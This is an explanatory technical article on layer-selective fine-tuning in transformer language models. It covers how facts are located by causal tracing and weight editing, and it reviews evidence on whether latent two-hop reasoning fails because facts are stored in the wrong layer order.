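# Fine-tuning selected layers to control where a language model stores facts

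## How transformers store facts and what freezing layers does

Layer-selective fine-tuning teaches a language model new material by changing the weights in only some of its layers. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and its weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that determine those predictions. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It can ordinarily change every weight, and restricting the changes to a range of layers chosen by the experimenter gives some control over where in the network a new fact is stored. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used this method to test whether models fail to combine two newly learned facts because the facts are stored in the wrong order across the layers. How much control the method gives depends on what "the fact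 is in this layer" means, and people use the phrase in at least three senses.

### One fact from prompt to answer

The training data of Balesni and colleagues includes the fact "Hay was born in Showing". They invented both the character and the city so that no model could have been trained on the fact before. They also chose names that are single tokens (the units into which a model splits text) in Llama 3, a family of models from Meta. For the prompt "Hay was born in", the correct continuation is "Showing".

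According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-weight version has 32 layers and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. So the prompt enters as four vectors, one per token. Each layer, also called a block, has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both add something to every vector. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

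$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the attention part's contribution and $m$ the MLP's. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, every layer reads from it and adds to it, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

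Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each of its heads (32 per layer in Llama 3 8B) copies something from the stream at one position into the stream at another, and it can only look backwards, so the position of "in" can draw on "Hay" but not the reverse. The MLP works on each position separately. In simplified form it computes

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F\,\sigma\big(W_I(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1})\big)$$

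where $W_I$ expands the vector (to 14,336 numbers in Llama 3 8B), $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that passes some of those numbers on and suppresses others, and $W_F$ shrinks the result back to the original size. One common reading treats this as a lookup table. The rows of $W_I$ detect patterns such as "this is Hay", and the matching columns of $W_F$ hold what to add when the pattern turns up.

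At the position of "Hay" the model has not yet reached "was born in". The layers can therefore add only general information about Hay there, of which the birthplace may be one item among many. The prediction happens at "in", whose vector starts out with nothing about Hay or birthplaces, so both have to arrive by attention. Geva and colleagues found roughly this division of labour in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models, for facts learned in pretraining:

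1. Early MLPs enrich the vector at the last token of the subject's name with many of the subject's attributes.
2. Information about the relation ("was born in") passes to the last position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute from the enriched subject. This pattern appeared in about 70% of predictions.

Researchers located the transfers by blocking attention from the last position to selected earlier ones, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45%. After the last layer, an output head converts the vector at "in" into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the model has recalled the fact, "Showing" gets the highest probability.

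### Causal tracing

The idea that facts have a location at all owes much to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the answer is "Seattle":

- The clean run processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves all the internal activations, meaning the vectors that the layers produce along the way.
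- The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually destroys the answer.
- The restored run repeats the corrupted one but puts back a single saved activation, at one layer and one position.

The indirect effect of an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention contributions only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

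They then tested the idea on weights, by rewriting one MLP matrix so that the Space Needle would be in Paris. On a standard editing benchmark this technique, ROME, produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any given fact equally well. If that is right, a fact's depth in the network is partly an accident of training, and an experimenter might choose it. (Whether tracing can guide the choice is another matter: Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that its results did not predict which layer was best to edit.)

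The location varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, applied causal tracing to 17 models, using 100 facts for each. In the GPT family and most Llama models, the early MLPs mattered most. (They call "early" what Meng and colleagues called "middle". For example, layer 15 of 48 is in the first third.) In Alibaba's Qwen models, and in the DeepSeek models built on a Qwen base, restoring early *attention* outputs had a large effect.

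That second finding is less certain than the first. When Choe and colleagues held a module at its corrupted value instead of restoring it, Qwen looked much like the other models. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, severing the most influential attention layers this way reduced the effect by about 8%, compared with 84% for the MLP layers. They attribute this to information taking other routes around a severed attention layer, and a further test, which zeroed each module's output over five consecutive layers, again pointed to attention. Models within a family can also differ. In that last test, Llama 3.1 8B followed the GPT pattern, while Llama 3.2 3B depended more on early attention. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the tracing on Google's Gemma-2-2B and finds that the MLPs' advantage over attention is greatest at layers 3 to 10.

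All this concerns facts that the models learned in pretraining, when every layer could change. Fine-tuning can store facts in other layers. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, found that models can learn new facts in both early and late layers, and that how the facts generalise depends on which layers learn them.

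### Fine-tuning with some layers frozen

To teach the model that Hay was born in Showing, one defines a loss that is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability:

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(\text{Showing} \mid \text{Hay was born in})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Gradient descent computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight (the gradient) and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Freezing restricts this rule to a trainable set $S$:

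$$\theta_S \leftarrow \theta_S - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_S} L(\theta)$$

The step size is $\eta$, and every weight outside $S$ keeps its old value. In layer-selective fine-tuning, $S$ is the set of weights in a range of layers. Practical optimisers rescale the gradient before the step, but they still update only the weights in $S$.

A frozen layer still computes. It also still takes part in determining the gradient, which is easy to overlook. Write $x^\ell$ for the vectors at all positions after layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ for what layer $\ell$ adds, so that $x^\ell = x^{\ell-1} + f_\ell(x^{\ell-1})$. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights of layer $k$ in a model with $N$ layers is

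$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x^N}\,(I + J_N)(I + J_{N-1})\cdots(I + J_{k+1})\,\frac{\partial x^k}{\partial \theta_k}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_\ell$ describes how the output of $f_\ell$ responds to its input. Every layer above $k$ contributes a factor, frozen or not.

A toy case makes the consequence concrete. Suppose the trained layer writes one number, $w$, and a frozen layer above it adds $c$ times that number, so that $(1+c)w$ reaches the output. The gradient for $w$ then carries the factor $1+c$. If $c = 3$, the frozen layer amplifies the signal fourfold and training will make heavy use of this direction. If $c = -1$, the frozen layer erases whatever the trained layer writes, the gradient is zero, and training never uses the direction at all. (Elhage and colleagues saw hints of real MLP neurons and attention heads that do this sort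 of erasing.)

In our example, the error in predicting "Showing" arises at the position of "in". The layer 5 MLP, acting at the position of "Hay", receives a training signal from that error only because attention in later layers carries information from "Hay" to "in". If layers 6 to 32 are frozen, they still shape the weight change in layer 5, because layer 5 has to write the birthplace in a form that their existing attention heads pick up and pass on.

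Researchers first froze layers to save resources. In *What Would Elsa Do?*, Lee, Tang and Lin (2019) examined how many layers of BERT and RoBERTa, two early transformers, need fine-tuning. They froze the first $N$ layers and trained the rest, and found that training about a quarter of the layers was enough for 90% of the full quality on most tasks. They wanted to save memory when adapting the same model to many tasks. An earlier study had already trained only BERT's top layers as a baseline. Later work, such as *A Semantic-Aware Layer-Freezing Approach to Computation-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Language Models* by Gu, Chen and colleagues (2024), aimed to reduce computation. When the first few layers are frozen, the backward pass can stop before it reaches them.

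Both of these approaches freeze layers from the bottom up. To control where facts were stored, Balesni and colleagues also had to train an early range of layers while keeping all the layers above it frozen. This saves much less, because the gradient still has to pass back through those frozen layers.

### Three meanings of "stored in layer k"

Suppose the training has worked and the model now completes the prompt with "Showing". The statement that the fact is stored in layer $k$ could mean any of these:

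- **Location of the change:** the weights that training altered are in layer $k$.
- **Causal role:** the altered weights in layer $k$ are necessary for recall (undo them and the answer goes away) or sufficient for it (put them alone into the original model and the answer appears).
- **Readability:** the answer can be read off the activations at layer $k$.

Freezing layers determines only where the weights can change. Frozen weights stay exactly the same by definition, so all of the change must be in the trained layers, and no experiment is needed to confirm this. The change may be spread unevenly among those layers, however. Training layers 1 to 12 might put nearly all of it into layer 11.

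Right after a single training stage, the weight change as a whole is trivially both necessary and sufficient for the model's recall of Hay, because removing it restores the original model, which was not trained on Hay, and adding it to the original gives the trained model. This doesn't identify a particular layer, and it is no longer automatically true once a later stage has changed other weights.

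Tests of causal role therefore have to intervene on the weights. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that replacing an activation, as causal tracing does, also overwrites everything earlier layers contributed to it, so one can't tell whether a component extracted the fact or merely passed it along. They instead copied fine-tuned weights into the original model at chosen token positions, and found two routes to a newly learned fact, one at the subject's name and one at the last token. For some models and phrasings, one route alone worked well. When each route is sufficient on its own, neither is necessary, so a route can meet only one half of the causal definition.

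Which components a model relies on to recall a fact also depends on the format of the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched for small sets of neurons and attention heads that serve one fact in one question format. In a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, with facts about countries' official languages, disabling such a set cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29 to 89%, but by no more than 8% for the same fact in other formats. Format can also determine whether a model recalls a fact at all. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on the same invented capitals, using sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". Both copies completed such sentences almost perfectly, but when given the list entry "- Capital of X:", one never produced the capital and the other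 did so 97.7% of the time. The only difference was that the second had earlier been trained on several phrasings of other facts. Failure to recall a fact in one format is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing from the weights.

Readability is a property of activations. Geva and colleagues measured it by applying the output head to intermediate vectors, as if the model ended there. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the vector for "Iron Man" gave high scores to "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the Hay example, a change in layer 5 might write a vector that doesn't give "Showing" a high score, and a frozen layer 20 might turn it into one that does. Freezing sets a lower limit on where the new answer can become readable, because below the first trained layer the activations for a given prompt are identical to those of the original model. From that layer upwards, the answer can become readable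 at any layer, since the frozen layers now receive different inputs and compute different outputs.

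## Why the order of facts across layers could matter

Answering the question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" requires two facts. In the training data of Balesni and colleagues, these are that Russ is married to Hay (the first-hop fact) and that Hay was born in Showing (the second-hop fact). Hay links the two facts and is called the bridge entity. A model can write out the bridge entity before it answers, which is a short chain of thought. Answering at once, with the bridge entity present only in the model's activations, is called latent two-hop reasoning, and models often fail at it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this ability with people's birth years, in models of 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens. The models recalled single facts nearly perfectly but had barely begun to show latent two-hop reasoning.

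According to the layer-order hypothesis, such failures result from where the facts are stored. A prompt goes through the layers once, from bottom to top, so the model has to retrieve the first-hop fact before it reaches the layer that holds the second-hop fact. If the second-hop fact is stored in a lower layer than the first-hop fact, the model can recall either one alone but can't chain them.

### The same two facts at layers 10 and 20

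Suppose that layer 10 of a 32-layer model holds Russ's marriage and layer 20 holds Hay's birthplace. In an idealised version of the computation:

1. At the position of "spouse", where attention has already brought in "Russ", layer 10 adds "Hay" to the residual stream.
2. Attention heads somewhere in layers 11 to 19 copy "Hay" to the last position of the prompt.
3. Layer 20 detects "Hay" there and adds "Showing", which the remaining layers pass on to the output.

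If the two facts swap places, layer 10 stores Hay's birthplace and layer 20 stores Russ's spouse. When layer 10 runs, the stream contains "Russ" and "spouse" but not "Hay", so the birthplace entry for Hay doesn't fire. Layer 20 then adds "Hay", but layers 21 to 32 don't store Hay's birthplace.

A longer prompt wouldn't help, because attention in layer 10 reads the other positions as they stood after layer 9. Information that first appears at layer 20 can affect only layers 21 and above, at its own position and every later one. It can reach earlier layers only if the model writes it out. If the model writes "Hay", that token enters at layer 1, and layer 10 can look it up. The hypothesis therefore fits a model that recalls both facts but can combine them only with a chain of thought.

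### What random placement predicts

If a model stores each fact once, at a random depth, the first-hop fact lies below the second-hop fact, which is the right order, in about half of all pairs (48.4% with 32 layers, because 1 pair in 32 lands in the same layer). Balesni and colleagues conclude that if layer order were the only obstacle, two-hop accuracy should be around 50%. They call this a lower bound because a model may store some facts more than once.

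Extra copies raise the figure quickly. Let each fact have $r$ copies at independent random depths, and ignore ties. The pair is usable if at least one first-hop copy lies below at least one second-hop copy. Only one arrangement rules this out: all $r$ second-hop copies at the bottom and all $r$ first-hop copies above them. There are $\binom{2r}{r}$ equally likely ways to arrange the two kinds of copy by depth, so

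$$P(\text{usable order}) = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{2r}{r}}$$

This gives 1/2 for one copy of each fact, 5/6 for two and 19/20 for three.

The observed accuracy is far from any of these. When Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models without controlling where the facts were stored, latent two-hop accuracy was at chance level in all of them. This might suggest that layer order isn't the main problem.

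### When all the facts gather in the same layers

That conclusion depends on the facts being spread out independently, which they may not be. Causal tracing suggests that recall of many different facts depends on the same few neighbouring layers. The invented facts are also very uniform, since every pair consists of a marriage and a birthplace. If training happened to put all the marriages in layer 20 and all the birthplaces in layer 10, every pair would fail.

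Clustering has a similar effect if the bridge needs some layers to travel from one position to another. Suppose every fact sits at random in a window of $w$ layers, and the second lookup has to come at least $g$ layers after the first. The share of usable pairs is then

$$P = \frac{(w-g)(w-g+1)}{2w^2} \qquad (g \le w)$$

Take $g = 4$. With facts spread over all 32 layers, 40% of pairs still work. In a window of five layers, 4% do. In a window of four, none do, and extra copies inside the window don't change that. (The gap is essential to this argument. With $g = 1$, even a five-layer window leaves 40% of pairs usable.)

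So near-zero accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning counts against the hypothesis if the facts are scattered, and is just what it predicts if they are clustered. Accuracy alone can't separate these cases, but an intervention on placement can. If an experimenter trains the first-hop facts into a lower range of layers and the second-hop facts into a higher one, and order was the only obstacle, accuracy should rise towards the level of single-fact recall. (It stayed close to chance when Balesni and colleagues tried this.)

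Something like the clustered case occurs in small transformers. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained an 8-layer model from scratch on invented facts and on two-hop questions about 95% of them. After very long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions about those facts. Its lower layers held the facts and resolved the first hop. Its upper layers held a second copy, but only of facts that had served as the second hop in some training question. For the other 5%, which the model had seen only as single facts, two-hop accuracy was still zero after 2 million training steps.

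Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated this with mixed pairs. The model learned to answer questions whose first-hop fact came from the 5%, but stayed near chance when the second-hop fact did. The hypothesis predicts this asymmetry if single-fact training leaves facts only in the lower layers. It also suggests that the copies in the formula above are far from independent, since a model makes an upper copy when training demands one. (Zhang and colleagues got much better results from a model that uses the same weights at two depths, where one copy can serve both hops.)

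It is unclear whether larger pretrained models duplicate facts in this way. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) measured how the number of two-hop answers that transformers can learn grows with model size. The growth was consistent with transformers learning each fact twice, but a search with trained probes found no evidence of two copies.

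### When models resolve each hop

For pretrained models and real facts, most of the evidence is about activations. Two early studies from 2024, both on models that are now several generations old, shaped the discussion.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, built TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested each hop separately in three sizes of Llama 2. For the first hop, they applied the output head to the vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and read off the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then checked how often this was higher than for a prompt about another song. For the second hop, they nudged the vector in the direction that raises this probability, and checked whether the model's output became more like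 its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance is 50% in both tests, and the figures are for the best layer:

| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

In the 7B model, both tests succeeded for 46% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance. Results varied widely between types of question, and the evidence for the full two-hop route was strong for up to 23% of types.

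The first hop improved with model size and the second did not, which is consistent with larger models resolving the bridge entity more reliably but still too late to use it. But the tests count only the direction of an effect, so a tiny rise in the probability of "Stevie" scores the same as a large one. They also provide little evidence about timing. The first-hop signal in the 7B model was strongest at the last layer, where no second lookup could follow, but the output head is designed to decode the last layer and may miss the same information in earlier layers.

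Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied timing in *Hopping Too Late*, using 82,020 two-hop queries they collected, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". For each of six models, they removed queries that the model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they removed this query if the model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared the queries each model got right with those it got wrong despite answering both single-hop questions correctly.

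To see what a vector encodes, they used a method called Patchscopes, which takes the vector from some layer and position and inserts it in place of a dummy word in a second prompt. That prompt invites the model to describe an entity, and they read what the model writes. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge (John Lennon) first became readable at the end of "Imagine" at layer 8.9 on average for correct queries and 11.9 for incorrect ones. The answer became readable at the last token at layer 13.5 for correct queries and 17.2 for incorrect ones. The bridge appeared before the answer, as the hypothesis requires, and both appeared later in the failures. The bridge's delay wasn't consistent across models, however. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures, and in Llama 2 7B the difference was only 0.2 layers.

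In their best-known experiment, back-patching, they recorded the vector at one layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the vector into an earlier layer at the same position. If the bridge had arrived too late for the layers that hold the second fact, this would let those layers use it. Back-patching produced the right answer for 32 to 66% of the queries that each model had got wrong. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 39% at the end of the first-hop description and 47% at the last token.

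These rates show that the models often had the necessary information and could use it when given more processing. They are weaker evidence that lateness caused the failures. A query counted as a success if any pair of source and target layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Judging the rates would therefore require knowing how often the same number of arbitrary patches would produce the right answer. *Too Late to Recall* (2025), which patches activations to repair a related failure in models that take images, includes a baseline with randomly chosen patching positions. Back-patching at the end of the first-hop description also worked best with vectors from low source layers. Biran and colleagues take this to mean that the patch helped the model complete the first hop, which is different from rescuing a late second hop.

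Some of the failures also have a rival explanation. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) tested Llama 2 7B on 568 prompts like "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model answered 52% correctly, but in 42% of cases it gave the bridge, Mozart's mother, as the answer. In those failures, information about the bridge reached the last position around layer 28, when only the last few layers could still look up the mother's spouse. This late arrival fits the hypothesis, but those layers did raise the probability of the right answer. They raised the probability of the bridge more, and an earlier lookup might have made the right answer the more probable of the two.

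### Answers that become readable before the bridge

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, published in January 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) question whether models resolve the hops in order at all. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, on questions with two, three or four hops that the models had answered correctly. If the hops happen in sequence, the first bridge should become readable at the subject's name before the final answer becomes readable at the last token. For Llama 3 8B they found:

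| Hops | First bridge, mean earliest layer | Final answer, mean earliest layer | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% |

On average, two-hop questions followed the expected order, which agrees with Biran and colleagues. But the answer came first in more than a third of the two-hop questions where both entities were readable. With four hops, the order reversed on average as well.

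Liu and colleagues explain this with a "recall-and-extract" account. In the lower layers, MLPs recall many entities related to the prompt, at several positions at once, and these may include the final answer before the model has identified a bridge. Attention in the upper layers then selects among them. On this view, the sequence that earlier studies reported is only the most probable route. In this account, back-patching works because it strengthens the early recall of the answer, rather than because it lets the model use a bridge found too late. The experiment therefore fits both accounts.

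To test whether the early recall matters, they corrupted single activations during an otherwise normal run. In GPT-J, corrupting lower-layer activations at the last tokens did more damage than corrupting those at the subject, and the difference grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, which showed the clearest inversion, the same corruption did much less damage. An early guess at the answer was readable in Llama 3 8B, but the model's output depended only weakly on that guess.

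The readings may also mislead because the model doing the reading has knowledge of its own, as Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* On questions about the attributes of entities, Patchscopes with Llama 3.1 8B scored 38% on average. The same model scored 64% when it got the input text and the question instead of activations. A vector that encodes only "the performer of Imagine" could yield "John Lennon" because the model resolves the description while reading the vector. Patchscopes also usually counts a success if the answer appears after insertion at any layer, which gives an early layer many chances to succeed by luck. Liu and colleagues tried to remove lucky hits by discarding the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. The four-hop inversion remained, but the average gap shrank from 1.4 layers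 to 0.2 under one version of the filter and 0.8 under another.

Token position matters as well as layer. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) swapped vectors between prompts that asked for the same relation of different entities. In early and middle layers, swapping the vector at the entity's own token carried the entity over in 90 to 100% of cases, compared with about 2.4% for swapping at the final token. In late layers the pattern reversed. A claim that a model resolves an entity "at layer 12" therefore means little unless it also gives the token position.

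If inversion is real, pretrained models give weaker support for the layer-order hypothesis, because a model can answer correctly without doing two lookups in sequence. The argument about Russ and Hay still mostly holds. For a real song, singer and mother, pretraining may have linked the question directly to the answer, which could make the answer readable early. Balesni and colleagues kept the two invented facts in separate documents, so the model has no direct link from Russ to Showing and has to go through Hay.

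### Changing the weights instead of the activations

Probing shows that some decoder can recover an entity from a vector, and patching shows that putting a vector in a particular place can change the output, but neither identifies the weights that hold the second-hop fact. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) come closer with an editing experiment in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*. They used an existing method to rewrite facts in the lower MLP layers of GPT-J, for example changing the capital of Spain to Hartford. They then asked two-hop questions in which the new fact was either the first hop ("The mayor of the capital city of Spain is") or the second ("The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is").

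After the edit, the model answered 64.3% of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop, but only 2.9% when it was the second. Before the edit, it had scored 51% and 42% respectively, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. On a larger benchmark, accuracy on questions where the edited fact came last rose from 6.5% to 33.4% when deeper layers were also edited using two-hop prompts.

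This is good evidence that a fact in the lower layers can serve as a first hop but hardly as a second. However, the deeper layers still held the old fact, Madrid, which competed with the new one, and this would not happen with an invented fact that has no older version.

Editing deeper layers was also not enough by itself. The original method scored 15.9% on multi-hop questions, and the full two-stage method scored 28.4%. Using two-hop prompts to edit only the lower layers gave 15.1%, and editing the deeper layers with ordinary one-hop prompts gave 17.7%, hardly better than not editing them. Editing deeper layers with one-hop prompts resembles layer-selective fine-tuning, in which the second-hop facts reserved for testing also reach the upper layers only through one-hop questions.

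## Choosing which layers to train

An experimenter who wants to store first-hop facts in a lower range of layers and second-hop facts in a higher one has to decide where each range begins and ends. Ease of learning is little help in choosing, because a model can learn a fact in almost any layer. Depth has much more effect on whether the model can then use the fact as one step of a longer inference.

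### Where a new fact can serve as a hop

The most direct evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who fine-tuned a 32-layer OLMo model on invented facts. They tested whether the model could combine each new fact with one learned in pretraining. They built two datasets, each from 20 invented names and 20 real cities.

In the First-hop dataset, the new fact is the first of two facts the model must combine. The model trains on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", and the test prompt is "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". To answer "Japanese", the model has to combine the new fact with its existing knowledge that people in Tokyo speak Japanese. In the Second-hop dataset, the new fact comes second. The model trains on "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", and the test prompt asks for the mayor of the city that contains a certain Tokyo temple. The model already knows where the temple is, so only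 the mayor is new. Feng and colleagues call the test sentences implications of the facts.

They scored the model by mean rank. For each prompt, they sorted the 20 possible answers by the probability the model gave them and noted the position of the correct one, counting from 0. A mean rank of 0 is perfect, and random ordering gives 9.5, the average of the numbers from 0 to 19. This measure is lenient because it compares the correct answer with only 19 alternatives, not with every other token in the vocabulary.

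They defined a component as one MLP or one attention head at a particular layer and token position, and looked for components in three roles. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components turn the prompt into an input that makes the informative components respond. Downstream components convert the informative components' output into the final answer, for example by turning Tokyo into Japanese.

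Each role has its own score. Let $R$ be the log-probability of the correct answer in the original model, and let $R[a \leftarrow b]$ be the same quantity after replacing $a$ with $b$. A prime marks values from the fine-tuned model. The informative score of component $C$ is the gain from giving the original model the fine-tuned weights of that component alone:

$$\mathcal{I}_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W_C'] - R$$

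For the downstream score, the component keeps its original weights $W_C$ but receives the input $z_C'$ that it would get in the fine-tuned model. If its output $y_C$ then makes the right answer more probable, the component was already able to process the new information:

$$\mathcal{D}_C = R[y_C \leftarrow f_C(z_C', W_C)] - R$$

An upstream component matters more once the layers after it have learned the fact. Its score compares the damage from replacing its output with an average value $y_C^*$, first with the new weights in the later layers and then with the old ones:

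$$\mathcal{U}_C = \big(R[W_{\text{late}} \leftarrow W_{\text{late}}'] - R[W_{\text{late}} \leftarrow W_{\text{late}}',\, y_C \leftarrow y_C^*]\big) - \big(R - R[y_C \leftarrow y_C^*]\big)$$

If the replacement lowers the log-probability by 2.1 with the new later weights and by 0.1 with the old ones, the score is 2.0. (In practice Feng and colleagues estimated all three scores from gradients, because performing every replacement separately would take too long.)

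For First-hop questions, the informative components were mainly early and middle MLPs at the tokens of the person's name, and the late MLPs and attention heads at the last token were downstream. For Second-hop questions, the informative components were mainly late MLPs at the last token, and the early and middle MLPs at the landmark's name were upstream. In both datasets, some late attention heads at the last token also stored part of the new facts. These results fit a model that does two lookups in sequence, with each new fact stored where the lookup for its hop happens.

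### The freezing experiment

Prompted by these scores, Feng and colleagues kept either the first 24 layers or the last 8 at their original weights and checked which facts and implications the model still got right. The table gives the mean ranks.

| Layers kept at original weights | "Lives in" facts | First-hop implications | "Mayor" facts | Second-hop implications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
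| 1–24, restored after training | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| 25–32, restored after training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| All (the original model) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| 1–24, frozen before training | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 25–32, frozen before training | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

The first and fourth rows are reference points. With ordinary fine-tuning of all the layers, the model learns the facts perfectly and does well on both kinds of implication, though Second-hop questions are harder. The original model is close to 9.5 in every column, which confirms that it hadn't already learned the facts.

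In the second row, the experimenters trained all the layers, then restored the original weights in layers 1 to 24, keeping only the changes in the last 8 layers. Performance on First-hop implications fell almost to chance, while the rank on Second-hop implications hardly changed (1.85 against 1.80). In the third row, they did the reverse and kept only the changes in layers 1 to 24. The model still answered every First-hop question correctly, but its rank on Second-hop questions worsened to 6.30, even though it still recalled nearly all the mayors when asked directly.

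For the last two rows, Feng and colleagues froze the layers first and trained the rest from scratch on the facts. The model now scored a perfect 0.00 on the facts themselves in both cases. With only layers 25 to 32 trainable, it did well on Second-hop implications (0.50) and badly on First-hop ones (6.50). With only layers 1 to 24 trainable, it did well on First-hop implications (0.10) and badly on Second-hop ones (6.60).

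Restoring weights after training shows where an unrestricted run happened to put the changes that the model needs. If the early layers learn a fact quickly, the loss falls and the late layers get little signal to learn it too. The late changes also developed alongside the early ones, so they may work badly once the early ones are gone. Freezing weights before training instead shows where training *can* put a fact when the other layers are frozen. For example, the late layers held little of the "lives in" facts after ordinary training (5.10) but learned them perfectly when the other layers were frozen (0.00). Layer-selective fine-tuning freezes weights beforehand, so the last two rows are the relevant ones for choosing a range.

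In those rows, second-hop implications came out better with the first 24 layers frozen (0.50) than with no restriction (1.80), which is encouraging for the method. A likely reason is the token position where the model looks up the fact. In "The mayor of Tokyo is", the early layers can look up the mayor at the token "Tokyo", and later attention heads can carry the name to the end. This doesn't help with the temple question, which doesn't contain the word "Tokyo". When only the last 8 layers can change, training can hardly use that route. It has to store the fact so that the model can look it up at the last token, using the information about Tokyo that attention has already brought there. In the temple question, information about Tokyo also appears at the last token, so the same lookup can work. The table doesn't test this explanation, but the explanation is consistent with the high informative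 scores of late MLPs at the last token.

The scores of 6.50 and 6.60 are probably partial failures, somewhat better than chance, because the mean rank from random guessing on 20 questions has a standard deviation of about 1.3. The table covers only one division of the layers, so it doesn't show which of the first 24 layers a first-hop fact needs. The freezing results are for OLMo alone. In a simpler test without freezing, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B also learned to use new facts as first hops at some learning rates, but did worse with new second hops. OLMo was sensitive to the learning rate too. At $10^{-5}$ it learned the facts as well as at $3 \times 10^{-6}$, but its ranks on the implications were clearly worse.

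Most importantly, one hop in every question was a fact the model learned in pretraining, whereas both hops are new for Russ and Hay. The table supports putting first-hop facts in low layers and second-hop facts in high layers, but each row tests only one of these placements.

The known half may also help because the model already has components that connect it to its implications. Feng and colleagues taught OLMo an invented kind of implication, using 80 names. If the model saw the implications before the facts they followed from, it learned them all but was significantly worse at drawing the same kind of implication for 20 new names. They conclude that a model builds the connecting components when it is trained on implications of facts it already knows. In layer-selective fine-tuning, the frozen layers can contribute only the connections that earlier training has built. The model has plausibly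 built them for marriages and birthplaces, which are common in ordinary text, but this is an assumption.

### Almost any layer can learn a fact

Feng and colleagues divided the layers into two large groups. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, tested much smaller parts of the model. They picked five targets in each of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, or 160 in total: the whole layer, its attention part, its MLP, and each of two matrices in the MLP (the up-projection $W_I$ and the down-projection $W_F$). They fine-tuned each target separately on the same 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, whose answers contradicted what the model had learned before.

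Training nearly any location produced almost perfect accuracy on the trained questions. Accuracy was most stable for the down-projection and occasionally dropped for a whole layer, a whole MLP or all of a layer's attention. Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

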